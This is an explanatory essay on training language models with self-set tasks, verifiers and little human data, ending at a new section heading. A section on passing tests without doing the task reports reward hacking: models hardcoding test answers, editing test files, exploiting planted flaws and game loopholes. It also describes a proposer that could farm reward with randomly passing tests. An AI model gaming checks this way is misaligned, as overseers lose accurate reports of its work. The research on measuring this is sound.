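Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) tried to learn a measure of interestingness in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*. Their system builds new concepts from old ones. For example, it can use multiplication to define "x divides y" as y = x × z for some z. A language model writes short programs that score how promising each concept is, and the system keeps the programs that lead to the best discoveries. These programs did better than hand-written measures in elementary number theory and finite fields. However, a discovery earned reward only if it appeared on a list of well-known concepts, so the system learned to predict what human mathematicians had found worthwhile.

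How much of this taste must come from human data depends on how much of mathematics could have developed differently. Prime numbers are so useful that almost any mathematical tradition might find them. Barkeshli and colleagues think it more plausible that other parts of mathematics are contingent, shaped by chance events as the history of life was. A machine could discover concepts like primes by looking for results that simplify many others, but it would need information about people to learn which contingent questions they care about.

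### AI proof in late 2026

Competition problems are no longer much of a test. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a leading undergraduate competition, with proofs in Lean.

Researchers have moved on to open problems. AlphaProof Nexus, a newer DeepMind system, solved 9 of 353 formalised problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection, according to Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems*. Two of the nine had been open since 1970. The system also proved 44 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences, typically for a few hundred dollars per problem. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that on 1 August OpenAI released solutions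 to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all with Lean proofs. OpenAI later published a proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the company released a Lean version alongside the paper.

In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson names another of OpenAI's results as a personal favourite. It is a proof that computing the permanent of an n by n matrix takes at least on the order of n² log log n arithmetic operations, slightly more than the n² entries in the matrix. The permanent is the same sum of products as the determinant, but without the minus signs.

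Translation into Lean has become much easier too. In September, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that Anthropic had formalised the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that this had "hardly caused a stir". Mathematicians can now have AI write their Lean code. This reduces the shortage of formal problems that AlphaProof's designers faced, but translation still requires a supply of existing problems.

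Aarhus University describes the strongest systems as typically combining general-purpose language models, such as GPT Pro and Gemini Pro, with software that lets them work as agents. These models learn from an enormous amount of human mathematics before they attempt a proof, so the systems did not start from axioms. The material they learn from may sometimes include the answer. Early in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro proved several Erdős problems, one of which turned out to have been a question in a 2012 Chinese team selection test.

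People also chose the problems. The Erdős collection reflects one mathematician's taste, and a research mathematician helped pick suitable questions for AlphaProof Nexus. No published system has combined Minimo's starting point with computing power close to that behind these results, so it is unknown whether such proofs require human text or human text is only the fastest way to reach them.

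## Code: tests, formal verification and self-set tasks

A computer can run a short program in a fraction of a second, so a model learning to code can get feedback on millions of attempts. This feedback is usually weaker than Lean's. Most checks on code try only a few inputs, so a model in training will eventually write wrong programs that pass.

### What each check proves

Suppose a model has to write a program that returns the largest number in a list. The simplest check is to run the program. If it finishes without an error, it is valid code, but it may have returned the smallest number instead.

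A test suite would catch that mistake, but it covers only the inputs its author chose. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that should recognise prime numbers but is tested only on the number 3. A program that answers "yes" to 3 and "no" to everything else would pass.

Formal verification proves that a program meets a written specification on every permitted input. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, the specification would require a non-empty list and state that the result is in the list and that no number in the list is larger. The model writes the program and hints for the proof, such as a loop invariant, which is a fact that stays true each time a loop repeats. Wilf and colleagues use Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. Verus turns the program, the hints and the specification into logical conditions,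 then passes them to an automatic solver, which tries to prove them.

A check is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. Test suites are generally unsound. Verus is sound relative to the specification, provided its own software has no bugs, but it is incomplete. A 1953 theorem by H. G. Rice implies that no general-purpose check on programs can be both sound and complete.

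As with statements in Lean, a specification may not mean what its author intended. For example, a specification for finding the largest number in a list might require the result to be at least as large as every number in the list, but omit that the result must itself be in the list. A program that always returns the largest number the computer can store would then satisfy it.

| Check | What acceptance shows | Who writes the standard |
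|---|---|---|
| The program runs | It did not crash on this input | Nobody |
| It passes tests | It gives the expected answers on the tested inputs | Programmers, or a language model |
| A verifier accepts it | It meets the specification on every permitted input | Specialists, or a language model |

Programmers routinely write tests alongside their code, so public software contains many tests. Far fewer people write formal specifications, and Wilf and colleagues name the shortage of examples as a main reason models have been poor at writing verified code.

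### What an imperfect check lets through

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a task and 10% are right. If the tests accept 95% of right programs and 5% of wrong ones, 95 right programs and 45 wrong ones pass, so about 68% of the accepted programs are right. On a harder task, where only 1% of attempts are right, the same tests accept an average of 9.5 right programs and 49.5 wrong ones. Only about 16% of the accepted programs are then right. In general:

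share of accepted programs that are right = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Here p is the share of attempts that are correct, a is the chance that the check accepts a correct program, and b is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If b is 0, every accepted program is correct in both cases. An incomplete verifier has a lower a, so it rejects some correct programs but lets no wrong ones into the training data.

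The same test suite is therefore least reliable on the hardest tasks, which many self-play methods reward a proposer for setting. Suppose the solver cannot do a task, but each wrong program it writes has a 5% chance of passing the tests. Over eight attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. If one does, the proposer earns a high reward for what looks like a hard but solvable task, and the solver learns from a wrong program.

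### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this problem by using tasks whose answers a computer can find by running code. A single language model both proposes and solves the tasks. Each task involves a program, an input and the program's output for that input, with one of the three missing.

For example, a program might remove duplicates from a list and sort what remains, so that the input 3, 1, 3 gives the output 1, 3. The model practises three types of task:

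- **Deduction:** given the program and the input, predict the output. The code executor runs the program and compares the results.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output, find an input that produces it. The executor runs the program on the model's answer, so 1, 3 is as good an answer as 3, 1, 3.
- **Induction:** given some pairs of inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program. The executor also tries it on pairs that the model has not seen.

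The check is exact for deduction and abduction because each question concerns a single run of one program. Induction relies on an ordinary test suite, in which hidden input-output pairs make it harder for a program to pass by listing the known answers.

The executor also screens the proposer's tasks. A program must run without errors, avoid certain modules that could interfere with the computer, and return the same output when run twice. The proposer sees several earlier tasks and has to write a different one. The collection began with a program that returns its input unchanged, though Zhao and colleagues say the model could have started without it.

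The solver earns 1 for a right answer. The proposer's reward depends on r̄, the average success rate of the solver's attempts:

r_propose = 0 if r̄ is 0 or 1, and 1 − r̄ otherwise

As in self-guided self-play, the proposer receives the highest reward for tasks that the solver only occasionally gets right. Both the proposer and the solver receive a penalty for badly formatted responses.

The main experiments started from two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter Alibaba model already trained on a large body of human text and code. Zhao and colleagues compared the results with those of models trained on problems that people had selected. The table below shows average scores on three coding benchmarks and on six mathematics benchmarks, with the mean of the two averages in the last column.

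| Starting model | Practice problems | Code | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 selected maths problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-set | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 selected coding problems | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Self-set | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

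The coding version of Absolute Zero beat the best model trained on selected problems by 1.8 points overall. In code alone, it led the best such model by 0.3 points, equivalent to one or two extra problems on HumanEval+, which has 164. More surprisingly, it gained 15 points in mathematics after practising only on code.

Self-set tasks compare less favourably when the starting model is the same. The plain Qwen2.5-7B scored better overall after practice on 57,000 selected problems than after practice on self-set tasks. So did Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which gained 4.5 points from human-selected problems and 3.2 from Absolute Zero. These results show that self-set tasks can compete with human-selected ones, but not that they are generally better.

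Larger coding models gained more. The overall improvement was 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion.

### Self-play with a formal verifier

The tasks in Absolute Zero are mainly about the behaviour of existing programs. Writing new programs is closer to what programmers do, but it normally brings back the problem of incomplete tests. Wilf and colleagues used Verus to remove this problem. Their proposer writes a specification, and their solver writes a program and the hints needed to prove that it meets the specification.

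The process began with 274 specifications that earlier researchers had translated from another verification language. These came from human-written problems, but the solver never trained on human solutions. In each round, it attempted every specification ten times, then learned to imitate one verified solution for each problem it had solved.

This method, called rejection fine-tuning, ignores failed attempts. Wilf and colleagues chose it because Verus is incomplete, meaning it can reject correct programs. An RL method that penalised every rejected program would therefore sometimes discourage correct ones.

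The proposer's weights do not change. Before each round, it receives 12 example specifications and is asked to write a new one at a stated difficulty. The examples are labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible according to how often the solver succeeded. The proposer controlled difficulty only loosely, as the solver passed 55% of attempts at problems meant to be easy and 36% at those meant to be hard.

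The experiments used a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, and the main experiment took about 24 hours on eight GPUs. The table shows how often the model's first attempt succeeded on the seed problems (Dafny2Verus) and on verified versions of two standard benchmarks it had not practised on.

| Training | Dafny2Verus | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompted with examples | 24.1% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
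| Seed problems only | 34.5% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Seed and self-set problems | 65.6% | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| The same, without checking solutions | 31.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% |

Without verification, the solver trained on everything it wrote, right or wrong, and its success rate roughly halved on all three sets. On the first two, it did about as well as a model trained on the seed problems alone, so the extra problems had barely helped. On HumanEval, it did little better than the untrained model.

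This experiment shows that self-play needed some check, but it doesn't show how proofs compare with a good test suite, because it didn't include a training run that used tests instead.

In a separate experiment, the solver practised on the specifications in each benchmark, again without solutions. Its first-attempt success rate on MBPP reached 36.8%, compared with 3.8% for a model that practised on the same specifications without inventing new ones. That 9.6-fold difference is somewhat misleading, since the second model had fallen below the untrained model's 6.5%.

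More self-set problems helped on some tasks. When the proposer wrote 32,000 problems a round instead of 4,000, success on MBPP rose from 21.8% to 32.0%, but success on HumanEval stayed at about 14%. Splitting 1,000 new problems over five rounds instead of one also raised success on Dafny2Verus from 21.0% to 42.3%.

Variety seems to matter more than exact difficulty. Removing the difficulty labels lowered Wilf and colleagues' average score from 43.3 to 40.9, while showing the proposer the same fixed examples every time lowered it to 38.7. The pattern was the same in Absolute Zero, where leaving the proposer untrained lowered the score by 1.4 points and no longer showing it earlier tasks lowered it by 3.0.

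### Self-play on real software

Short, self-contained programs are a small part of software work. A repository, which holds a software project's files, may contain thousands of interdependent functions. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model to break and repair real repositories. They started with the version of Meta's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model from before its RL stage.

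As proposer, the model explores a repository, works out how to run its tests, introduces a bug, and deletes or weakens the tests that would reveal it. As solver, it sees the damaged code and the missing tests, and has to make all the relevant tests pass. If it fails, its faulty repair can become a new bug for it to fix.

Automatic checks screen each bug. The chosen tests must pass on the original code, and some must fail on the damaged code. If the bug spans several files, restoring any one of them must make at least one failing test pass, which shows that the change to each file contributes to the bug.

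The proposer's reward is −1 for a bug that fails these checks and −0.8 for a valid bug that the solver always or never fixes. Otherwise it is:

r = 1 − 1.8s

Here s is the share of attempts that succeed. One success in eight attempts gives a reward of 0.775. The reward is highest when successes are rare, but eight attempts are too few to reliably tell a very hard bug from an impossible one, so the proposer does best by aiming for a success rate of about 20%.

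After training, the model's solve rate rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the 731 problems in SWE-Bench Pro. It also did better throughout training than a model trained in the same repositories with human-written issue descriptions and ready-made tests. The benchmarks describe issues in ordinary English, which the self-play tasks never did.

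The method still relies on a lot of human work, since people wrote the repositories, the test files used to check whether a repair is correct, and the record of past changes. When Wei and colleagues simply asked the model for bugs, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Asking it to remove large pieces of code worked better, and mixing this with bugs made by undoing past changes worked best. Those past changes include programmers' repairs, which show the model where real software has gone wrong.

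### Why self-set tasks need human material

Tests can show that a bug breaks a program, but not whether anyone would make that mistake. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to insert bugs into working programs and fix them, with unit tests as the only check. The bugs became harder, and the model got better at fixing them. Its performance on realistic bugs rose at first and then fell, with the largest drop on bugs that people had written or edited.

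The researchers then added a pool of 900 reference bugs. They rewarded the proposer for creating similar bugs and included some from the pool in the solver's practice. This raised the average repair rate by 7.0 percentage points over ordinary self-play, with gains of 11 points on bugs from language models and 3.4 points on bugs that people had written or edited. This small sample of realistic mistakes was enough to counter much of the drift. Only about 450 of the bugs involved human authors or editors, and the other half of the pool came from language models' ordinary coding mistakes.

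In theory, a proposer that writes its own tests could do worse than drift. Wei and colleagues point out that it could write a test that passes at random 20% of the time, whatever the solver does. The proposer would earn nearly the maximum reward indefinitely, and the solver would learn nothing. Requiring consistent results would not solve the problem, because the test could instead pass or fail the solver's code based on an arbitrary calculation from its text.

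A proposer with less freedom could still concentrate on one narrow skill. For instance, if long multiplication is hard for the solver, the proposer can set only multiplication problems with more and more digits. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend basing tasks on large and varied collections of real code, and stopping self-play before the proposer finds such strategies.

In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the value of human material in a broader setting. Instead of working on repositories, their model writes small interactive environments in Python, including the rules and scoring code, and then practises in them. As the proposer, the model also writes a hint for each environment. The proposer's reward depends partly on whether the solver succeeds about half the time and partly on how much the hint improves the solver's results, since a large improvement indicates that the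 task is possible but not yet mastered.

For each new environment, the proposer reads a document from a human-written collection. It draws on 15,000 documents on mathematics and science for games and reasoning puzzles, and another 15,000 from a code collection for tasks that involve software tools. Training on environments based on the mathematics and science documents raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average on eight benchmarks from 50.2 to 58.3, compared with 53.0 after training on a fixed set of 400 hand-built environments.

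Without the documents, the average was 53.5, so most of the gain disappeared. A measure of variety among the environments fell from 0.68 to 0.04, and late in training the proposer produced the same rotating maze 41 times in a row. The documents gave the proposer new subjects to write about, but did not supply tasks or answers.

A model may learn little that is new even from tasks that look varied. *R-Diverse*, a 2026 paper on self-play for reasoning, found that early gains often fade because differently worded questions keep repeating the same underlying patterns.

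### Passing tests without doing the task

Training changes the rate at which a model's errors pass the tests, which the false-acceptance calculation treats as fixed. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts use a trick that always passes the tests, and the other 99% are honest attempts that pass 10% of the time. If the model learns to imitate its accepted attempts and its honest attempts do not improve, the trick will appear in about 9% of its attempts after one round of training, 50% after two and 91% after three. Its measured score will rise rapidly while it learns less and less about programming.

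Researchers call this reward hacking, or test gaming when the reward comes from tests. For example, a program might contain the expected answers to the visible tests, or the model might edit the test files. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that a program that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones is not always a case of reward hacking, because it may be an honest attempt with a bug that the visible tests miss. The study used a monitor to look for specific signs, such as values copied from the tests or answers written directly into the code.

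ImpossibleBench offers another way to measure gaming. It changes the tests in ordinary coding tasks to contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by gaming them. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses it to study models after RL in coding environments with exploitable tests. Some of the models had first received character training, which teaches a model to follow chosen rules or values, but this did not prevent test gaming. The paper also examines how rewarding test gaming affects a model's character.

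Models also take shortcuts after training. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven AI agents machine-learning tasks with planted flaws, such as test data that overlapped with the training data. An agent could get a high score by exploiting the flaw instead of building a model that would work on new data. Judges classified 57.1% of the submitted solutions as reward hacking. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate, 20.8%, and Claude Opus 4.6 the highest, 76.1%. Both models now have successors, so these rates may be out of date. Instructions that stressed valid results did not reliably reduce reward hacking.

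The behaviour can also develop within a single session, without any change to the model's weights. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), language models played a series of text games that contained a deliberate loophole. Three of the five models tested in this setting exploited it. They often needed several games to find it, but after using it once, they almost always used it again.

Changing the environment blocks known shortcuts more directly than changing the instructions does. Wei and colleagues restore the original test files before grading a repair, so the solver gains nothing by editing them. They also delete the repository's history, where the solver might otherwise find the correct code. Even with both measures, the tests can accept a wrong repair.

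Formal verification removes the benefit of memorising test answers, because the specification also covers inputs that the solver has never seen. The solver can still exploit anything the specification leaves out. When a proposer writes the specifications, there may be no person who knows what they were supposed to require.

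## What "zero data" methods owe to pretraining on human text

The Absolute Zero model set its own practice problems, but it had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code. The same is true of almost every other language model that developers describe as trained without data. Practice may have given these models new abilities, or it may only have made them more reliable at things they could already do occasionally. In the second case, pretraining limits how much a model can improve through practice.

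### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The model that brought this question to wide attention was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained while developing R1. Developers usually have a language model imitate worked solutions before it starts RL. DeepSeek skipped that stage because it suspected that human ways of reasoning might hold the model back. In the training that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, the model made 16 attempts at each question. It earned reward for a correct final answer and for marking off its reasoning from its answer, but nothing in the reward depended on how it reasoned. As in many RL methods for language models, training compared each attempt with the group's average, here by giving it a score:

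A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r is the attempt's own reward. If 4 of the 16 attempts earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. DeepSeek calls this method group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and many later studies use it.

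Over about 5.3 million attempts, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches.

R1-Zero saw no worked solutions at this stage, but the model it started from had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. DeepSeek acknowledges that this text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of reasoning, which let the model produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. Some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese within solutions, probably because most of its pretraining text was in those languages. DeepSeek's roughly 80,000 reasoning questions for RL came largely from exams, programming contests and other human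 sources.

### Pass@k

One way to find out what a model could already do is to give it many attempts at each problem before RL begins. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has probability p of being right, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that is right 1% of the time will probably look incapable if tested once, but its pass@256, the chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts, is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%.

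Averaged over a set of problems, pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems on 1% of attempts, and after training it solves 80 of them on every attempt and the other 20 on none. Its pass@1 rises from 1% to 80%, while its pass@256 falls from 92% to 80%.

The measure is informative only if k is realistic, because even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. Lucky guesses can also inflate it. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts. Researchers therefore have to check the reasoning as well as the answer, or use tasks such as programming, where guessing rarely works.

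### The dispute over new abilities

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and usually overtook them. In one run, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition-style problems and tested it on 821 similar ones and on MATH-500, an easier set.

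| Training steps | Similar problems, pass@1 | Similar problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the starting model solved 23 at least once, and an RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Guessing does not seem to explain the starting model's results. The researchers read its correct answers to the hardest problems it had solved and found valid reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge.

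Yue and colleagues conclude that RL made good solutions more frequent without adding new kinds of reasoning. They attribute this to pretraining: a pretrained model earns some reward because it writes sensible text, but that also means it rarely tries anything far from what it has read. A model trained to imitate R1's solutions beat the same starting model at every k they tested, so the network could learn to solve more problems than RL had taught it to solve.

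Researchers at Nvidia reached a different conclusion later in 2025 with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). They trained for over 2,000 steps on a wider mixture of tasks, including logic puzzles. They used a KL penalty but periodically replaced its reference policy with a newer version of the model. The trained model beat its starting model even at large k, and solved some tasks that the starting model had failed on every attempt.

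The choice of tasks probably explains part of the disagreement. A model that can already solve 96% of MATH-500 within 256 attempts has almost no room to show a new ability there, but plenty of room on an unfamiliar kind of puzzle. Longer training can't be the whole explanation, because pass@256 kept falling as Yue and colleagues trained for longer. The KL penalty can't be either, because adding a small one to their method left pass@1 about the same and lowered pass@128.

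### Why a model can learn and still lose coverage

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, June 2026) offers a more specific explanation, which is that most RL updates cannot raise pass@256. If a model's success rate on a problem rises from 1 in 8 to 1 in 2, its pass@1 gains 37.5 percentage points, but its pass@256 was already almost exactly 100%. Raising the rate from 0 to 1% adds only one point to pass@1 but 92 to pass@256. Yet most of standard training goes to problems that the model already solves at least once in eight attempts. Those updates concentrate probability on a few solutions, which can make success on other problems rarer.

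In their run, training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the problems raised average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the starting model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number that it had solved became unsolvable in 256 attempts. The researchers then trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, where the model can only learn to avoid the wrong answers. This raised pass@256 above the starting model's level on difficult benchmarks.

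*Flat-RLVR* (2026) measured gains and losses separately and found that GRPO newly solved 5.4% of problems and forgot 6.3%. A small fall in total coverage can therefore hide a fair amount of learning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL can go beyond the starting model's abilities if training uses problems near the limit of what each model can solve.

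Other recent results favour the view that RL mostly improves reliability. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that RL made models much better at recalling facts within 64 attempts, but that the advantage shrank as the number of attempts approached 256. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect reasoning mistakes from a model's internal activity at 13 points in its training. The classifiers worked about equally well throughout, while the model's pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. The researchers say this proves that the knowledge was already there. The starting pass@256 supports that claim for most of the problems, but some new learning could also explain the further rise.

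The same test gives a similar result for self-set problems. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi found that Absolute Zero's models beat their starting models at small k and fell slightly behind at large k, although the drop was not statistically significant. They also argue that self-play cannot produce a solution that has zero probability under the starting model. This rules out little in theory, because language models normally give every token some probability, but in practice a solution with a probability of one in a trillion will never appear in training.

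Denser rewards can help a model learn behaviour it rarely produces, much as reward shaping does in games. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a small model produced a target behaviour about 0.5% of the time. Training that rewarded only complete success failed, while training that also rewarded partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50%. The behaviour was not new by the pass@k standard, although the paper presents it as new, because a model with a 0.5% success rate has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256).

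The distinction between a new ability and a more reliable one therefore depends partly on the choice of k. It also matters less in long tasks. A model that gets each step right half the time will rarely complete ten steps, while a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete them in about 90% of attempts. Over a hundred steps, the first model has practically no chance and the second succeeds about 37% of the time. RL could thus make practically impossible tasks possible without teaching the model any step it had never performed before. Most of the experiments in this dispute used short problems and models much smaller than today's leading systems, so they provide little evidence of how far this effect extends.

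### Random and wrong rewards

If RL mainly draws on abilities a model gained in pretraining, even a poor reward might be enough to improve its performance. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with five different rewards. Before this training, its accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4%.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
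|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a 50% probability | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, yet they produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. The effect depended heavily on the model. Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models usually gained little from random or wrong rewards, and sometimes got worse.

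Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math learned in pretraining to write Python code as part of its reasoning. Before RL, it did so in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. Training with any of the rewards that ignored correctness raised the share of answers with code to around 90% or more. But this shift cannot explain the whole gain. If both accuracies had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have raised overall accuracy only to 60.9%, a gain about half as large as the one from random reward.

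A later version of *Spurious Rewards* explains how random reward can strengthen a model's habits. GRPO limits how much each update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with probability 0.9 stops falling at 0.72, but its upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach. The limit therefore restrains decreases but not increases for likely tokens, so random rewards tend to make them more likely.

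Other researchers suspect that Qwen had memorised the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest of a MATH-500 problem from its first 60% in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The gains from random reward also largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, whose problems were too recent to have been in the model's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that a standard chat format had lowered the model's starting score, so some of the apparent learning was only the model adjusting to the format.

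Memorisation by Qwen is not the full explanation either. In October 2026, *Probe with Participation Trophies* reported that random reward raised the accuracy of an OLMo-2 model from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The practice questions were strings of random tokens with an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The instruction was enough to make the model practise writing solutions, even with no problem to solve. The outcome was very different when the model was given only the random tokens. Whether a model benefits seems to depend on what it can already do and on whether the prompt brings that out.

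A higher score after RL is poor evidence that the model learned anything from the reward, unless the researchers also train with a random reward and test on problems written after the model's pretraining. This matters for claims about "zero data" training because many of them are based on experiments with Qwen models.

### Habits the model must already have

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied which habits from pretraining help a model learn from practice. They used Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Two models with 3 billion parameters each, Qwen and Llama, started with similarly low scores and received the same RL training. Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

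Before reinforcement learning (RL), Qwen checked results, abandoned failing approaches, set intermediate goals, and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write examples of these habits and trained Llama to imitate them before RL. After RL, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. It did just as well when every example reached a wrong answer, so the improvement came from the habits rather than from correct solutions. Longer examples filled with meaningless tokens did not help, so the improvement was not simply due to Llama writing more.

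RL strengthened the habits that helped with Countdown, especially checking and backtracking, and weakened some others. It did not create the helpful habits in Llama within 250 steps. A longer run might have, but the result fits the arithmetic of exploration in StarCraft.

The researchers also taught Llama the habits by pretraining it further on mathematical web pages that they had chosen and processed to emphasise those habits. This worked about as well as the examples from Claude. A model's ability to improve by practice can therefore depend on how often its training text shows people checking their work or changing their minds.

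*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested the role of earlier exposure with artificial reasoning tasks, which let the researchers control exactly what each model had seen. It found that RL could extend a skill to a rare context if pretraining had included a small but sufficient amount of that context. A program generated the pretraining data in this experiment, so such exposure does not have to come from people.

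### Pretraining on data with no human origin

Removing human text altogether has been much harder than removing worked solutions. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) started with a randomly initialised network and alternated between ordinary next-word prediction and RL on a summarising game. The reward did not rise in any of four runs, and the model's output soon became nonsense. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) attributes this kind of difficulty to the enormous number of possible word sequences, and proposes starting with artificial tasks that use far fewer tokens.

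Another approach keeps next-token prediction but replaces the text with the output of programs. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used cellular automata, which are grids of cells that repeatedly update based on their neighbours' states. Each grid had 12 by 12 cells, each with ten possible states, and a small random neural network set the update rule. Every sequence had a different rule, so the model could predict the next grid well only by inferring the rule from the earlier ones.

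The researchers trained models on 164 million tokens of these sequences and then on ordinary text, code or mathematics. Compared with models that started from random weights, these models had about 4–6% lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) in the main tests and learned up to 1.6 times faster. Starting with the grids even worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of human text. This is plausible because the models were later trained on billions of tokens of text anyway, and the grids provided a different kind of training.

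Most of the benefit came from the network's attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. The models had apparently learned the general skill of using earlier parts of a sequence to predict later ones. Gains on reasoning tests were mixed. Accuracy on school maths problems rose from 36.6% to 37.9% with 32 attempts, while scores on a broader set of tasks rose from 25.9% to 36.5% with four attempts. On programming, the first-attempt gain was not statistically significant.

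The models learned nothing about words from the grids. Before the language stage, the researchers discarded the layers that represent individual tokens, so each model had to learn its vocabulary from human text. That text made up at least 96% of the training tokens.

Broader kinds of generated data also have gaps. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) trained models on the results of random calculations and found that they then needed less real data, but its model still failed at some simple artificial tasks. Results from image recognition suggest that pretraining may sometimes save training time more than it adds knowledge. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) cites a 2019 finding that object detectors trained from scratch could match pretrained ones if they trained for longer.

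The most complete attempt to remove human data, *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik et al., 2026), combines generated text with self-play. It starts with two randomly initialized networks, whereas Absolute Zero starts with a pretrained model. One network writes programs for a universal Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can run any program, and the other learns to predict their output. The first network is rewarded when the second improves. It also trains on mutated versions of earlier programs, which helps it explore.

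Such a system could in principle learn a lot about patterns, counting and computation, because these do not depend on people. But like agents that invent their own code in self-play, it would still have to learn human language from people, and it could not learn from the output of its programs which questions people want answered.

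## Training on one's own output without an outside check

A language model trained repeatedly on its own text, with no outside check, risks model collapse. How much it degrades depends on whether the original data stays in the training set and how the model selects outputs to train on.

### A bell curve that narrows

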